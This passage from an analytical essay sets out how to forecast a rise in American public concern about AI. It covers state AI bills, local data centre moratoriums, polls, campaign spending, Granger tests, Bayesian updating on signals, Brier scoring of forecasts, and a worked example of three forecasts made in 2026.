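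Even a consistent count of bills can mislead, partly because legislators copy one another. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 to stop the construction of data centres until Congress protects the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June, and legislators in six states introduced ten similar ones. A tracker could record twelve bills for essentially one idea. The federal versions were also largely symbolic. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) calls passage of a nationwide moratorium "far-fetched", but a sponsor can please supporters with a bill that has no chance of passing.

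AI bill filings surge in January because most state legislative sessions start then. Legislators had filed more than 150 AI bills in 19 states by January 13, 2026, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and many other states carry bills over from odd years to even ones. The fairest comparison is therefore with the number filed by the same date two years earlier.

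Experts and lobbyists can get a bill written without any public demand. *The Power of Economic Interests* argues that organised interests control part of the legislative agenda if they shape what members of Congress discuss. California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models in 2025, when almost nobody named AI as the country's biggest problem, so specialists probably influenced those laws more than voters did.

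### Better legislative measures

An analyst can learn more from what happens to a bill after its introduction, when it starts to cost other legislators time or votes.

| Measure | Advantage over introductions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes | Members take a position on the record | The chair decides which bills get a vote |
| Cosponsors from both parties | Support extends beyond one party | Signing a bill costs little |
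| Amendments | Somebody expects the bill to matter | The changes may weaken it |
| Enactments | A majority has agreed | They come late |

The number of AI laws enacted would have been a misleading measure of public concern in 2026. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 a year earlier, and the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. Yet the share of Americans who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI did more harm than good rose by eight points. Babwah Brennen thinks the Trump administration's efforts to stop state AI laws may have discouraged some states. A national count also combines legislatures that pass very different shares of their bills. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* found that across the five most common topics in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a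 quarter.

The share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties also hardly changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in the first half of 2026. But Republican states began to act on companion chatbots, which are programs that act as a friend or partner, and similar topics. In 2025 only California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed such laws or similar ones. A party that controls a whole state government doesn't need cosponsors from the other party, so counting how many states run by each party act on the same topic is probably the better measure of agreement.

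Legislators may also have chosen child safety and data centres partly because the federal government was less likely to challenge state laws on those subjects. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a challenge to state AI laws but made exceptions for both.

Analysts need to read amendments as well as count them, because some weaken the law they amend. In 2026, Colorado's legislators greatly narrowed their 2024 law against discrimination by algorithms. An analyst who counted all legislative activity as a sign of rising concern would have misclassified this amendment.

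### Data centres as a possible forerunner

Local governments moved faster than states or Congress. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had acted to pause data centre construction, while governors and state lawmakers hesitated. New York was an exception. S&P Global reports that in July its governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres.

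The number of places that have acted depends on what counts as action. Deseret News (2026) cites a tracker that found 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums in April, most of them for six to twelve months. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban. GatherGov, which searches the records of local meetings, found "concrete action" in 632 places, but that count includes staff studies and proposals not yet adopted.

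The trackers of stopped projects don't agree on the trend. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. Its count fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that another tracker, Relae, found 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion, but Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts it at about $130 billion.

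Dollar totals are a poor measure of public feeling because one huge project can dominate a quarter's total and, according to Heatmap, only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The share of contested projects that developers cancel would be a steadier measure, and Heatmap puts it at about half for 2026.

Voters have been more consistent. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure listed in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centres in Monterey Park, California (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). By the day after the November midterms, voters had decided 47 local measures that year and favoured tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

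Ballot measures are harder for lobbyists to shape than bills, because industry has little say once residents have put a measure on the ballot (MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns developers of this). But residents organise these votes where opposition is already strong, and the places that passed restrictions in November were small and rural (Industrial Info Resources, *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins*).

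National polls show that the opposition is broad. In March, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). A Quinnipiac poll in September found 72% opposed, and in October 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, as EconoTimes reports. However, respondents to that Gallup question could rate every issue as extremely important.

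### Whether the anger is about AI

Fear of AI does not seem to drive the opposition. Opponents do not appear to talk about AI, and their numbers do not appear to rise and fall with worry about it.

A draft law in Memphis listed electricity, water, noise, traffic and air quality among the reasons for a pause, and Marshalltown, Iowa, gave a similar list. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The Port Washington measure was about whether voters must approve large tax districts. Local governments have power over land use but not over AI models, so officials may prefer to cite water and noise, and their stated reasons are not conclusive.

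The timing is better evidence. Between Annenberg's winter and summer surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed. Buildings that use enormous amounts of power also seem to provoke opposition whatever their computers are used for. *Moratorium Nation*, an inventory that starts in 2018, lists a handful of moratoriums that year on cryptocurrency mining in Washington state, before AI was involved. It shows almost none from then until the end of 2023, and a surge in 2025 and 2026 as developers proposed data centres in places with no zoning rules for them.

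There are some signs of wider concern. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium in November although it had no applications for large data centres. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before developers proposed specific projects. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, presumably many from people who would never live near it. But all of this could happen without any fear of AI, because people can learn from other towns' experience with power bills.

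A pollster could settle much of the question with an experiment that asks three random groups about different proposals for a nearby site: an AI data centre, a data centre for banks and hospitals, and a factory that uses as much power and water. About 350 people per group, before allowing for weighting, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% opposed. If all three groups objected equally, local disputes would be a poor early sign of concern about AI.

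For now, an analyst should track data centre disputes separately and give them little weight in forecasting the shift. The disputes could still feed concern about AI later. Among the people Jones has surveyed since 2024, mentions of water and electricity have multiplied as reasons for opposing AI itself. The analyst should also watch for residents raising AI's effect on jobs or children in petitions and council meetings about data centres, which would be a sign that they had begun to connect the building with the technology.

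### Campaign money and the view from Congress

Candidates can lose if they misjudge what voters care about, so the messages they pay to advertise are evidence of what they think voters care about. The useful measure is the share of advertising money that candidates in close races spend on messages about AI. Donations from AI companies instead indicate what those companies want from Congress.

Suppose a committee funded by AI companies spends $20 million, but only $1 million of it on advertisements that mention AI, because immigration and prices win more votes. Candidates in close races spend $100 million on advertising, including $3 million on AI. (These figures are invented.) The candidates have the most to lose from misjudging what voters care about, and they put only 3% of their advertising into AI, even though a journalist could truthfully report $20 million of AI money in the election.

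Election results are a weak substitute for this measure. Lansing (2026) reports in *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* that candidates funded by Anthropic had mixed results in November. One winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, but he ran in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies are based.

Candidates' silence about AI is also hard to interpret. Candidates prefer to campaign on issues where voters trust their party, and in September neither party was clearly more trusted on AI. Some candidates may have avoided the issue for that reason, even where voters cared about it. Heavy advertising about AI by both candidates in an ordinary district would therefore be stronger evidence that voters care than an absence of ads would be that they don't.

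Congressional aides make a similar judgement without spending money. In spring 2026 Punchbowl News asked senior aides which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms.

| Issue | All staff | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and cost of living | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| The economy | 74% | 68% | 80% |
| Energy | 14% | 8% | 19% |
| AI and data centres | 6% | 7% | 5% |

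The staff were right that the cost of living would overshadow AI. Their offices log letters and calls from constituents, so they may notice a new complaint before national pollsters do. But they hear mostly from people motivated enough to contact them, who resemble the partisans in *Who Leads?* more than the general public. If a later survey put AI at 20%, with similar increases among both parties' staff, an analyst would have good reason to look for the same change among voters. She would also need to check the figure for energy, since some aides may have counted power bills there.

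### The White House accord and the November lawsuit

A large government action or lawsuit can be a response to public concern, a cause of it, or neither. The dates help narrow down which.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. AI's salience was still near zero in September, so the accord can't have been a response to mass concern. It came 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown and five weeks before the midterms, so the executives' warnings and the high level of worry in polls are more likely reasons.

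The accord could raise or lower the salience of AI. In Wlezien's terms, people who believe the government has AI under control see a smaller gap between the policy they want and the one they get, so they are less likely to name AI as a problem. But if a company missed a deadline or an auditor found something alarming, reporters could write about a broken promise.

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Their complaint cites warnings by company leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. A few organisations can file a suit without wide public support, so the filing is evidence of alarm among experts and activists, much like a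 bill drafted by specialists.

The case is more likely to matter as a cause of concern. If the companies fail to have it dismissed, it could bring internal documents and sworn testimony into the news. Courts announce most hearings in advance, so an analyst can record the level of news coverage and of searches expressing worry beforehand. She would still struggle to isolate the effect of the filing itself, because it came nine days after the midterms and six days before the public statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

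## Combining the signals into a probability

Suppose that in one month searches expressing worry about AI double, newspapers print more stories about people AI has harmed, and two senators who had ignored the subject give speeches about it. To estimate how much more likely a shift has become, an analyst needs to know how often such signals come before a shift and how often they appear when none follows. The analyst also needs to know whether the searches, stories and speeches are independent evidence or reactions to the same event.

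### Testing whether one series leads another

The Granger test, which researchers used on news and searches about Ebola, checks whether an indicator's past values improve a forecast made from a series' own past. If *y* is the share of people naming an issue in Gallup's poll and *x* is the number of news stories about it, a version that looks back two months is

*yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + c₂xₜ₋₂ + eₜ*

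where *e* is whatever the equation fails to predict. If news doesn't help, *c₁* and *c₂* are both zero. The analyst fits the equation with the news terms and again without them, adding up the squared errors each time. She then calculates

*F = ((errors without news − errors with news) / terms added) / (errors with news / (months − coefficients))*

Suppose she has 60 months of data, and adding the news terms reduces the sum of squared errors from 30 to 26. The full equation has five coefficients, two of them for news, so *F* = (4/2)/(26/55) = 4.2. If news had no predictive value, an *F* at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

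The equation includes the poll's past results because a news count can look predictive just by rising alongside a poll that was already rising. In the climate study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, no measure remained significant once the model included the previous quarter's concern.

The analyst should count stories from the four weeks before a poll's interviews begin. Gallup interviewed people for its July 2026 poll from July 1 to 19, so a count of all July's stories would include 12 days of news that no respondent could have seen before answering. If both series have been climbing for years, she should also test their monthly changes instead of their levels, because two unrelated upward trends can pass a test of levels.

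Passing the test doesn't prove that news causes concern, since one event may affect both. A forecaster can still use news to predict concern, as long as the delay between them stays roughly the same next time.

A fitted equation nearly always fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data, so the analyst also needs to forecast months she didn't use to fit it. She could fit the equation to the first 40 months, forecast the 41st, record the error, then add that month to the data and forecast the next. She must use only figures that were available at the time, which rules out Google Trends data that a later peak has rescaled. If the indicator doesn't reduce the errors over the last 20 months, she should drop it, whatever its *F* value.

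For AI, even crude forecasts are hard to beat. From January to September 2026, Gallup put technology at 1% in April, August and September and below 0.5% in the other six months. Always predicting zero would have missed three times, by one point each, and repeating the previous month's figure would have missed four times. Such small movements are mostly rounding and sampling error, which no indicator can predict. The analyst therefore has to test indicators on issues where concern has really moved, such as fuel prices and immigration, and assume that AI would behave similarly.

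### Searching too widely

An analyst with 20 indicators might test each at delays of one to five months, which makes 100 tests. At the usual 5% level, about five will pass even if none of the indicators predicts anything. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%.

The tests are not independent, because one month's news resembles the next month's. The expected number of false positives is still five, but they cluster. A single coincidence can make an indicator pass at delays of two, three and four months, which may look like three separate confirmations.

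Suppose that three of the 100 tests reflect real leads, and each has a 60% chance of passing. On average 1.8 of them will pass, along with 4.85 of the other 97, so only 27% of the apparent leads will be real. If the analyst repeats the successful tests on data she set aside, about 1.1 real leads and 0.24 false ones will survive, so 82% of the remaining leads will be real.

She could instead use a much stricter significance threshold for each test, such as 0.05% instead of 5%. That would reduce the expected number of false positives to 0.05, but with only a few years of monthly data, it would also reject most real leads. She would do better to test fewer indicators and choose one delay for each in advance, based on how the indicator is supposed to work.

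Tests that an analyst runs and forgets also count. If she tries four lists of search terms and keeps the one that fits best, she has run four times as many tests as she recorded. Google's engineers had the same problem on a far larger scale with Flu Trends.

### Updating on one signal

Bayes' rule combines a starting probability with new evidence. The starting value here is the base rate of 8% per half-year, which comes from counting how often other little-mentioned issues rose in Gallup's polls. Suppose that a signal appears before 70% of shifts and in 15% of half-years without one. When it appears, the probability of a shift becomes

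*(0.08 × 0.70) / (0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.15) = 0.056 / 0.194 = 29%*

There would be 80 shifts in 1,000 half-years, and the signal would come before 56 of them. It would also appear in 138 of the 920 half-years without a shift. Because shifts are rare, most of the signal's appearances would be false alarms, even though it precedes most shifts.

Odds are easier to work with when there are several signals. A probability of 8% is odds of 8 to 92, or 0.087. The analyst multiplies this by the *likelihood ratio*, which is 0.70/0.15, or 4.67, and gets odds of 0.41, which is again a probability of 29%. A second, independent signal of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4.67 again, to 1.89, a probability of about 65%. If a signal fails to appear, she multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.85 instead, which lowers the probability.

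| Base rate per half-year | One signal, absent | One signal, present | Two independent signals, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 9% | 31% |
| 8% | 3% | 29% | 65% |
| 15% | 6% | 45% | 79% |

The 70% and 15% are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI, because the shift in mass concern has not yet happened. An analyst could estimate them from other issues, but if a signal had preceded seven of ten past shifts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

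The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because there are many periods without a shift. A rate of 15% may be too low for searches. Searches about AI and jobs surged in late 2023 and again in autumn 2025, and no shift followed either time. That is two false alarms in the seven half-years from January 2023 to June 2026. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, one signal would raise the probability from 8% to only 17%.

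### Signals that share a cause

The jump from 29% to 65% assumes that the two signals are conditionally independent, meaning that one signal's appearance doesn't make the other more likely, either among half-years that end with a shift or among those that end without one. If the second signal always appears when the first does, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 29%.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that, among half-years when worried searches surge, news coverage also surges in 85% of those that end in a shift and 60% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for news is then 0.85/0.60, or about 1.4, and a surge in coverage raises the probability from 29% to about 37%.

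News, searches and leaders' statements are rarely independent. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, other executives and politicians responded, and reporters covered the argument. People who read those stories may then have searched for the subject. One leader's essay could therefore trigger all of the analyst's alarms. The measures can also share data. If she estimates a statement's audience by counting the outlets that report it, she is partly counting the same articles as in her news index.

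She can check for overlap in periods when no shift followed. If two signals each appear in 15% of such periods and are independent, they should appear together in about 2% of them. If they appear together in 9%, the second accompanies the first 60% of the time, as in the example above.

With too little history for that check, it is safer to treat news, searches and statements as one group and update once for all three. She would decide beforehand what counts as a group signal, such as at least two of the three staying at twice their normal level for two months. Official employment data come from employers and households rather than from the news, so a rise in layoffs could justify a separate update. But if the layoffs caused the news stories, those two signals also overlap.

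### The AI Digest survey

Human forecasters can use evidence that no formula includes, so their record is worth comparing with that of simple rules. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025, including Gallup's technology figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

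| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
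| Americans naming technology in Gallup's question | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two of the five technical tests and missed badly only on Cybench. On Gallup's question, they expected a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, but the actual rise was about 0.2. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the standard error of a four-month average at that level is only about 0.2 points.

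The outcome depends a little on how AI Digest treated Gallup's asterisks, which mark readings below 0.5%. Its exact figure was 0.625%, which would be the average of two readings of 1% and two asterisks if each asterisk counted as 0.25%. Counting them as zero would give 0.5%.

Some respondents whose forecasts were above 5% expected job losses and safety worries to draw the public's attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a round number such as 1% or 2%, thinking that concern would grow but remain small. It also suggests that people who work on a technology may overestimate how much it matters to everyone else.

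That last explanation can't be complete. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the organization's own staff did particularly well on the Gallup question, though some of them had predicted faster progress on RE-Bench than occurred. Someone can apparently expect rapid progress in AI without expecting the public to respond quickly.

Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Test scores are also easier to forecast because the best score never falls, whereas people who name AI as a concern one month can name petrol prices the next.

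Other groups have also forecast this percentage. In December 2024, the odds on the Manifold market *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* implied a median of about 1%, with an 18% chance of a result above 5%. In February 2025, ten members of a Harvard student group on AI safety forecast 1.24% on Metaculus.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value | Error in percentage points |
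|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 2% | 1.4 |
| Harvard students | 1.24% | 0.6 |
| Metaculus, AI Digest's question | 1.15% | 0.5 |
| Manifold | about 1% | 0.4 |
| No change from September–December 2024 | 0.38% | 0.2 |

A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than all four. Metaculus' *FAQ* cites research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock in which combined forecasts outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but here most people erred in the same direction. This is only one question in one year, so it can't show that forecasters always overestimate concern about AI.

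### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Metaculus forecasters have since lowered their estimate of the share of Americans who will name AI or technology in January 2028, from 19.3% in August 2025 to 11.7% by July 2026. The site counted 136 forecasters on the earlier date and 96 on the later one, so a change in who was counted may explain part of the fall.

The reasons listed beside the later Metaculus estimate all support a lower figure. One is that technology was still below 0.5% after three years of rapid progress. Another is that even the largest issues get modest shares, with inflation at 9% and immigration at 14%. In September 2026, 11.7% would have put AI in third place, behind the government and the cost of living. AI could go from 1% to third place in 16 months, since inflation rose from 2% or less to 17% in six months, but very few issues have had a similar rise.

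Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) collects forecasts of a date instead of a percentage. As time has passed, the predicted date has stayed about equally far in the future.

| When people forecast | Median date | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 15, 2026 | 13 months |
| July 2025 | April 26, 2026 | 10 months |
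| Autumn 2025 | December 8, 2026 | about 13 months |

The December 2024 date, from Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, belongs to a version of the question tied to whether the presidential candidates had discussed AI in their 2024 debates. The comparison is probably fair, because forecasts for the two versions were nearly the same in mid-2025, when the tied version's median was April 4, 2026 (Metaculus, 2023).

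A forecast date can keep receding without being a mistake, because if an event has the same chance of happening in every period, the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited. A median wait of one year implies a chance of 1 − √0.5, or 29%, in each half-year. The base rate of 8% per half-year implies a median wait of about four years. These two rates aren't strictly comparable, because concern could go mainstream in Metaculus' sense without AI reaching 3% in Gallup's polls, or the reverse. But an analyst who agrees with the Metaculus forecasters should be able to name evidence that justifies a rate more than three times the base rate.

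The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, although she too had overestimated public concern. In January 2026 she published a new forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for Gallup's technology figure in December 2026 is 2%, with a one-in-five chance that it is below 1% and a one-in-five chance that it is above 7%. A smooth curve through those points gives very roughly a 40% chance of a reading of 3% or more. A single reading can reach 3% more easily than a three-month average, but 40% is still high compared with the 15% base rate for a shift within a year.

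Cotra calls the Gallup figure an awkward measure and would prefer to track AI's typical rank among issues. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August, AI had reached her technical milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Gallup's technology figure was 1% that month, the same as in December 2025.

Bettors on Manifold have also forecast worry about AI. In *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, a market on the last YouGov poll of 2026, they gave an 86% chance that more Americans would think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits than think the reverse. Worry is already so common that we could learn little about salience from such a result.

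Some impressive-sounding odds depend on a condition that is subjective or easy to meet. In March 2026, bettors gave a 63% chance to Manifold's *AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*, but that market resolves according to the opinion of Rob Toews, the Forbes writer who made the prediction. Manifold bettors also gave a 67% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's question in 2028. AI and abortion were each at 1% in both August and September 2026, so AI could meet that condition without rising.

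### Scoring the forecasts

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. Because he gives no probability, readers can later judge whether he was right but not whether he was too confident. An analyst should give a probability, a deadline and the poll that will settle the question.

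She can then use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and what happened:

*Brier score = (probability − outcome)²*

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the shift happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster says 29% and no shift follows, she scores 0.29², or 0.084. If a shift does follow, she scores 0.71², or 0.504. She averages the scores over many forecasts.

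The standard to beat is a forecaster who always says "no shift". With a base rate of 8%, that forecaster is right 92% of the time, while someone who predicts a shift whenever the illustrative signal appears is right only 84% of the time. An analyst who is right nine times out of ten may therefore have no skill. The "no shift" forecaster never warns of a shift, but analysts whose probabilities score worse than that forecaster's would do better to ignore their signals.

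The table shows the long-run average for several forecasters, assuming that the base rate and the signal's 70% and 15% are exactly right.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0.080 |
| Always says 8% | 0.074 |
| Updates on one signal | 0.063 |
| Updates on two independent signals | 0.050 |
| Sees the same signal in two forms and counts it twice | 0.089 |

In this example, a forecaster who counts one signal twice does worse than one who never predicts anything. She gives a 65% chance of a shift whenever the signal appears, but a shift follows only 29% of the time.

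She can correct such overconfidence once she has a record of past forecasts. *Platt scaling* multiplies the logarithm of her odds by one number and adds another, using the two numbers that would have made her past forecasts most accurate. In the double-counting example, it would turn 65% back into 29%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews tournaments for automated forecasters on Metaculus, reports that this correction improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is a larger improvement than the analyst gets in the table by switching from a constant 8% to using one signal.

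But a record on AI alone would take too long to build. The "no shift" forecaster has always been right about AI so far, and he will be until a shift happens. She would need about 270 independent forecasts to show that her signal beats a constant 8% by two standard errors. She could collect them faster by making the same kind of forecast for every issue at 1% or less in Gallup's table. There were 25 such issues in January 2026, so forecasting each one every six months would give her about 270 forecasts in five and a half years. She could also test the method on Gallup's older tables first. She would still need more than 270 forecasts because they would not be fully independent, since one war or epidemic can lift several issues at once.

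## A worked example: American concern about AI in 2026

Suppose that on March 31, July 31 and September 30, 2026, an analyst estimated the probability that American concern about AI would shift within six months, using only material published by each date.

This rule excludes several polls that now seem to belong to those months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished interviewing for its first AI survey on March 20 but didn't publish the results until May 7. It finished the second on July 19 and published it on August 10, so on July 31 she had only one reading, which can't show a trend. AP-NORC's September poll came out on October 8, too late for her third forecast. Gallup publishes faster. It dated its July results July 23, four days after the last interview, so she could probably use each month's reading by the end of that month.

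The example also leaves out the worried-query ratio and the frame index, because nobody seems to have published either for these dates. She could download old search data now, but she would be choosing the search terms after learning how the year turned out.

### Three forecasts

The table shows what she would have known on each date. A dash means that the example has no reading for that date.

| Signal | March 31 | July 31 | September 30 |
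|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup's technology figure, last three readings | Below 0.5% each month | Below 0.5% each month | Below 0.5%, 1%, 1% |
| Running total of rises in that figure (alarm at 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI as first or second issue on Puck's list | – | 4% in June and July | – |
| Worry | More people than before expected harm in daily life | 43% expected more harm than help in June, 39% in July | Harm in daily life little changed since March; workers' fear for their jobs up |
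| Leaders' statements | No large burst | AI workers ask Washington for help | Executives, Trump and Obama all speak out |
| Laws and data centres | More than 150 state AI bills by mid-January | 109 state AI laws by July 1, down from 121 a year earlier | White House accord; opposition to local data centres up 12 points since winter |
| People naming an economic problem | 32% | 28% | 31% |
| People naming war in the Middle East | 5% | 3% | 7% |
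| Starting value | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| **Probability of a shift within six months** | **4%** (2% to 15%) | **8%** (2% to 15%) | **12%** (3% to 20%) |

On **March 31** she did not yet have the 8% base rate, because the count behind it ended in July. She could have used Gallup's 2001 table instead, in which 15% of little-mentioned issues rose in the half-year of the September 11 attacks. If one half-year in four were like that and no issues rose in the others, the long-run rate would be about 4%.

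The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day before, reported that a growing number of Americans saw AI doing more harm than good in their daily lives, and that seven in ten thought it would cut jobs. But worry had also risen in 2023 and 2025 without a rise in salience, so she would have had little reason to go above 4%.

By **July 31** her starting value had doubled for reasons unrelated to AI. The war with Iran had pushed two rarely mentioned issues over the threshold, which made such rises look more common. Polls that listed AI as an option gave her no reason to go above that value. In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts which issue should be Congress's top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). AI was listed for the first time, and 1% chose it, compared with 15%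 for government corruption. In Puck (2026), AI tied with taxes and drug abuse at 4% when first and second choices were combined.

The parties had also given people little guidance on AI. When Pew Research Center asked adults in July which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither.

**September 30** is the hardest of the three dates to judge. Dario Amodei had published his call for a slowdown only 18 days earlier, and politicians had joined the argument. The analyst's rule requires at least two of the three measures (news, searches and statements) to stay at twice their normal level for two months, so it was too early to tell whether this burst would count.

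She could allow for that by weighing both outcomes. Suppose that such a signal precedes 70% of shifts and also appears in 30% of half-years without one. From a starting value of 8%, the probability rises to 17% if the signal appears and falls to 4% if it doesn't. If she thought the burst had a 60% chance of lasting long enough, her forecast would be

*0.6 × 17% + 0.4 × 4% = 12%*

The 60% is a guess. With these figures, the signal would appear in about a third of half-years, so she is already treating September as unusual. Even then, 12% is less than half the rate implied by the Metaculus forecasts of when concern about AI would go mainstream.

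### Worry in the autumn polls

Several polls in September found a great deal of worry about AI, including those reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was published on the day of the third forecast.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Result | Change on the same question |
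|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Saad | Published September 15; workers | 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete | Up 7 points in a year |
| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | September 18–21 | 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | Concern "rising quickly", according to the title |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too quickly | – |
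| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30; adults nationwide | 53% expect more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | Little changed since March |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | – |

Only the Gallup and Quinnipiac questions with a stated change let the analyst measure a trend, and their results conflict. Both may be right, because a worker can become more afraid of losing her job without changing her view of AI in daily life, and because Gallup's change covers a year and Quinnipiac's only six months.

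The workers' result is also less certain than it looks. If Gallup interviewed 500 workers each year and the design effect was 2, the standard error of the change would be 3.8 points, so a seven-point rise would be slightly under two standard errors.

Quinnipiac's flat result is more surprising because the poll followed widely reported warnings about AI agents going out of control. The warnings may have come too recently to affect the result, or people may not connect that danger with their daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked directly, more people were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

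The 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were only somewhat concerned. Still, when asked what AI companies should do, 47% of Americans chose slowing down and another 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

Concern can appear to rise between two polls because fewer respondents in the second gave no opinion. In March, 57% of people told Blue Rose Research (2026) that AI was moving too fast, and in September 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly. But 15% of the Blue Rose respondents said they were not sure, while only about 3% of AP-NORC's gave no view. Among people with an opinion, the share was 67% in March and 66% in September, which shows no sign of a rise. This comparison is still rough because the two firms recruit their respondents differently.

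### AI in the midterm vote

Americans voted on November 3, seven weeks after the burst of warnings. If AI had become a leading issue in that time, polls of voters should have shown it.

The largest survey, the AP Voter Poll, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, healthcare and the war.

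Polls before the election had similar results. In AP-NORC's polling, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) describes a poll in which half of registered voters called the economy extremely important and half said the same of healthcare. The Iran war came third. Saad found the same three issues at the top of Gallup's October list.

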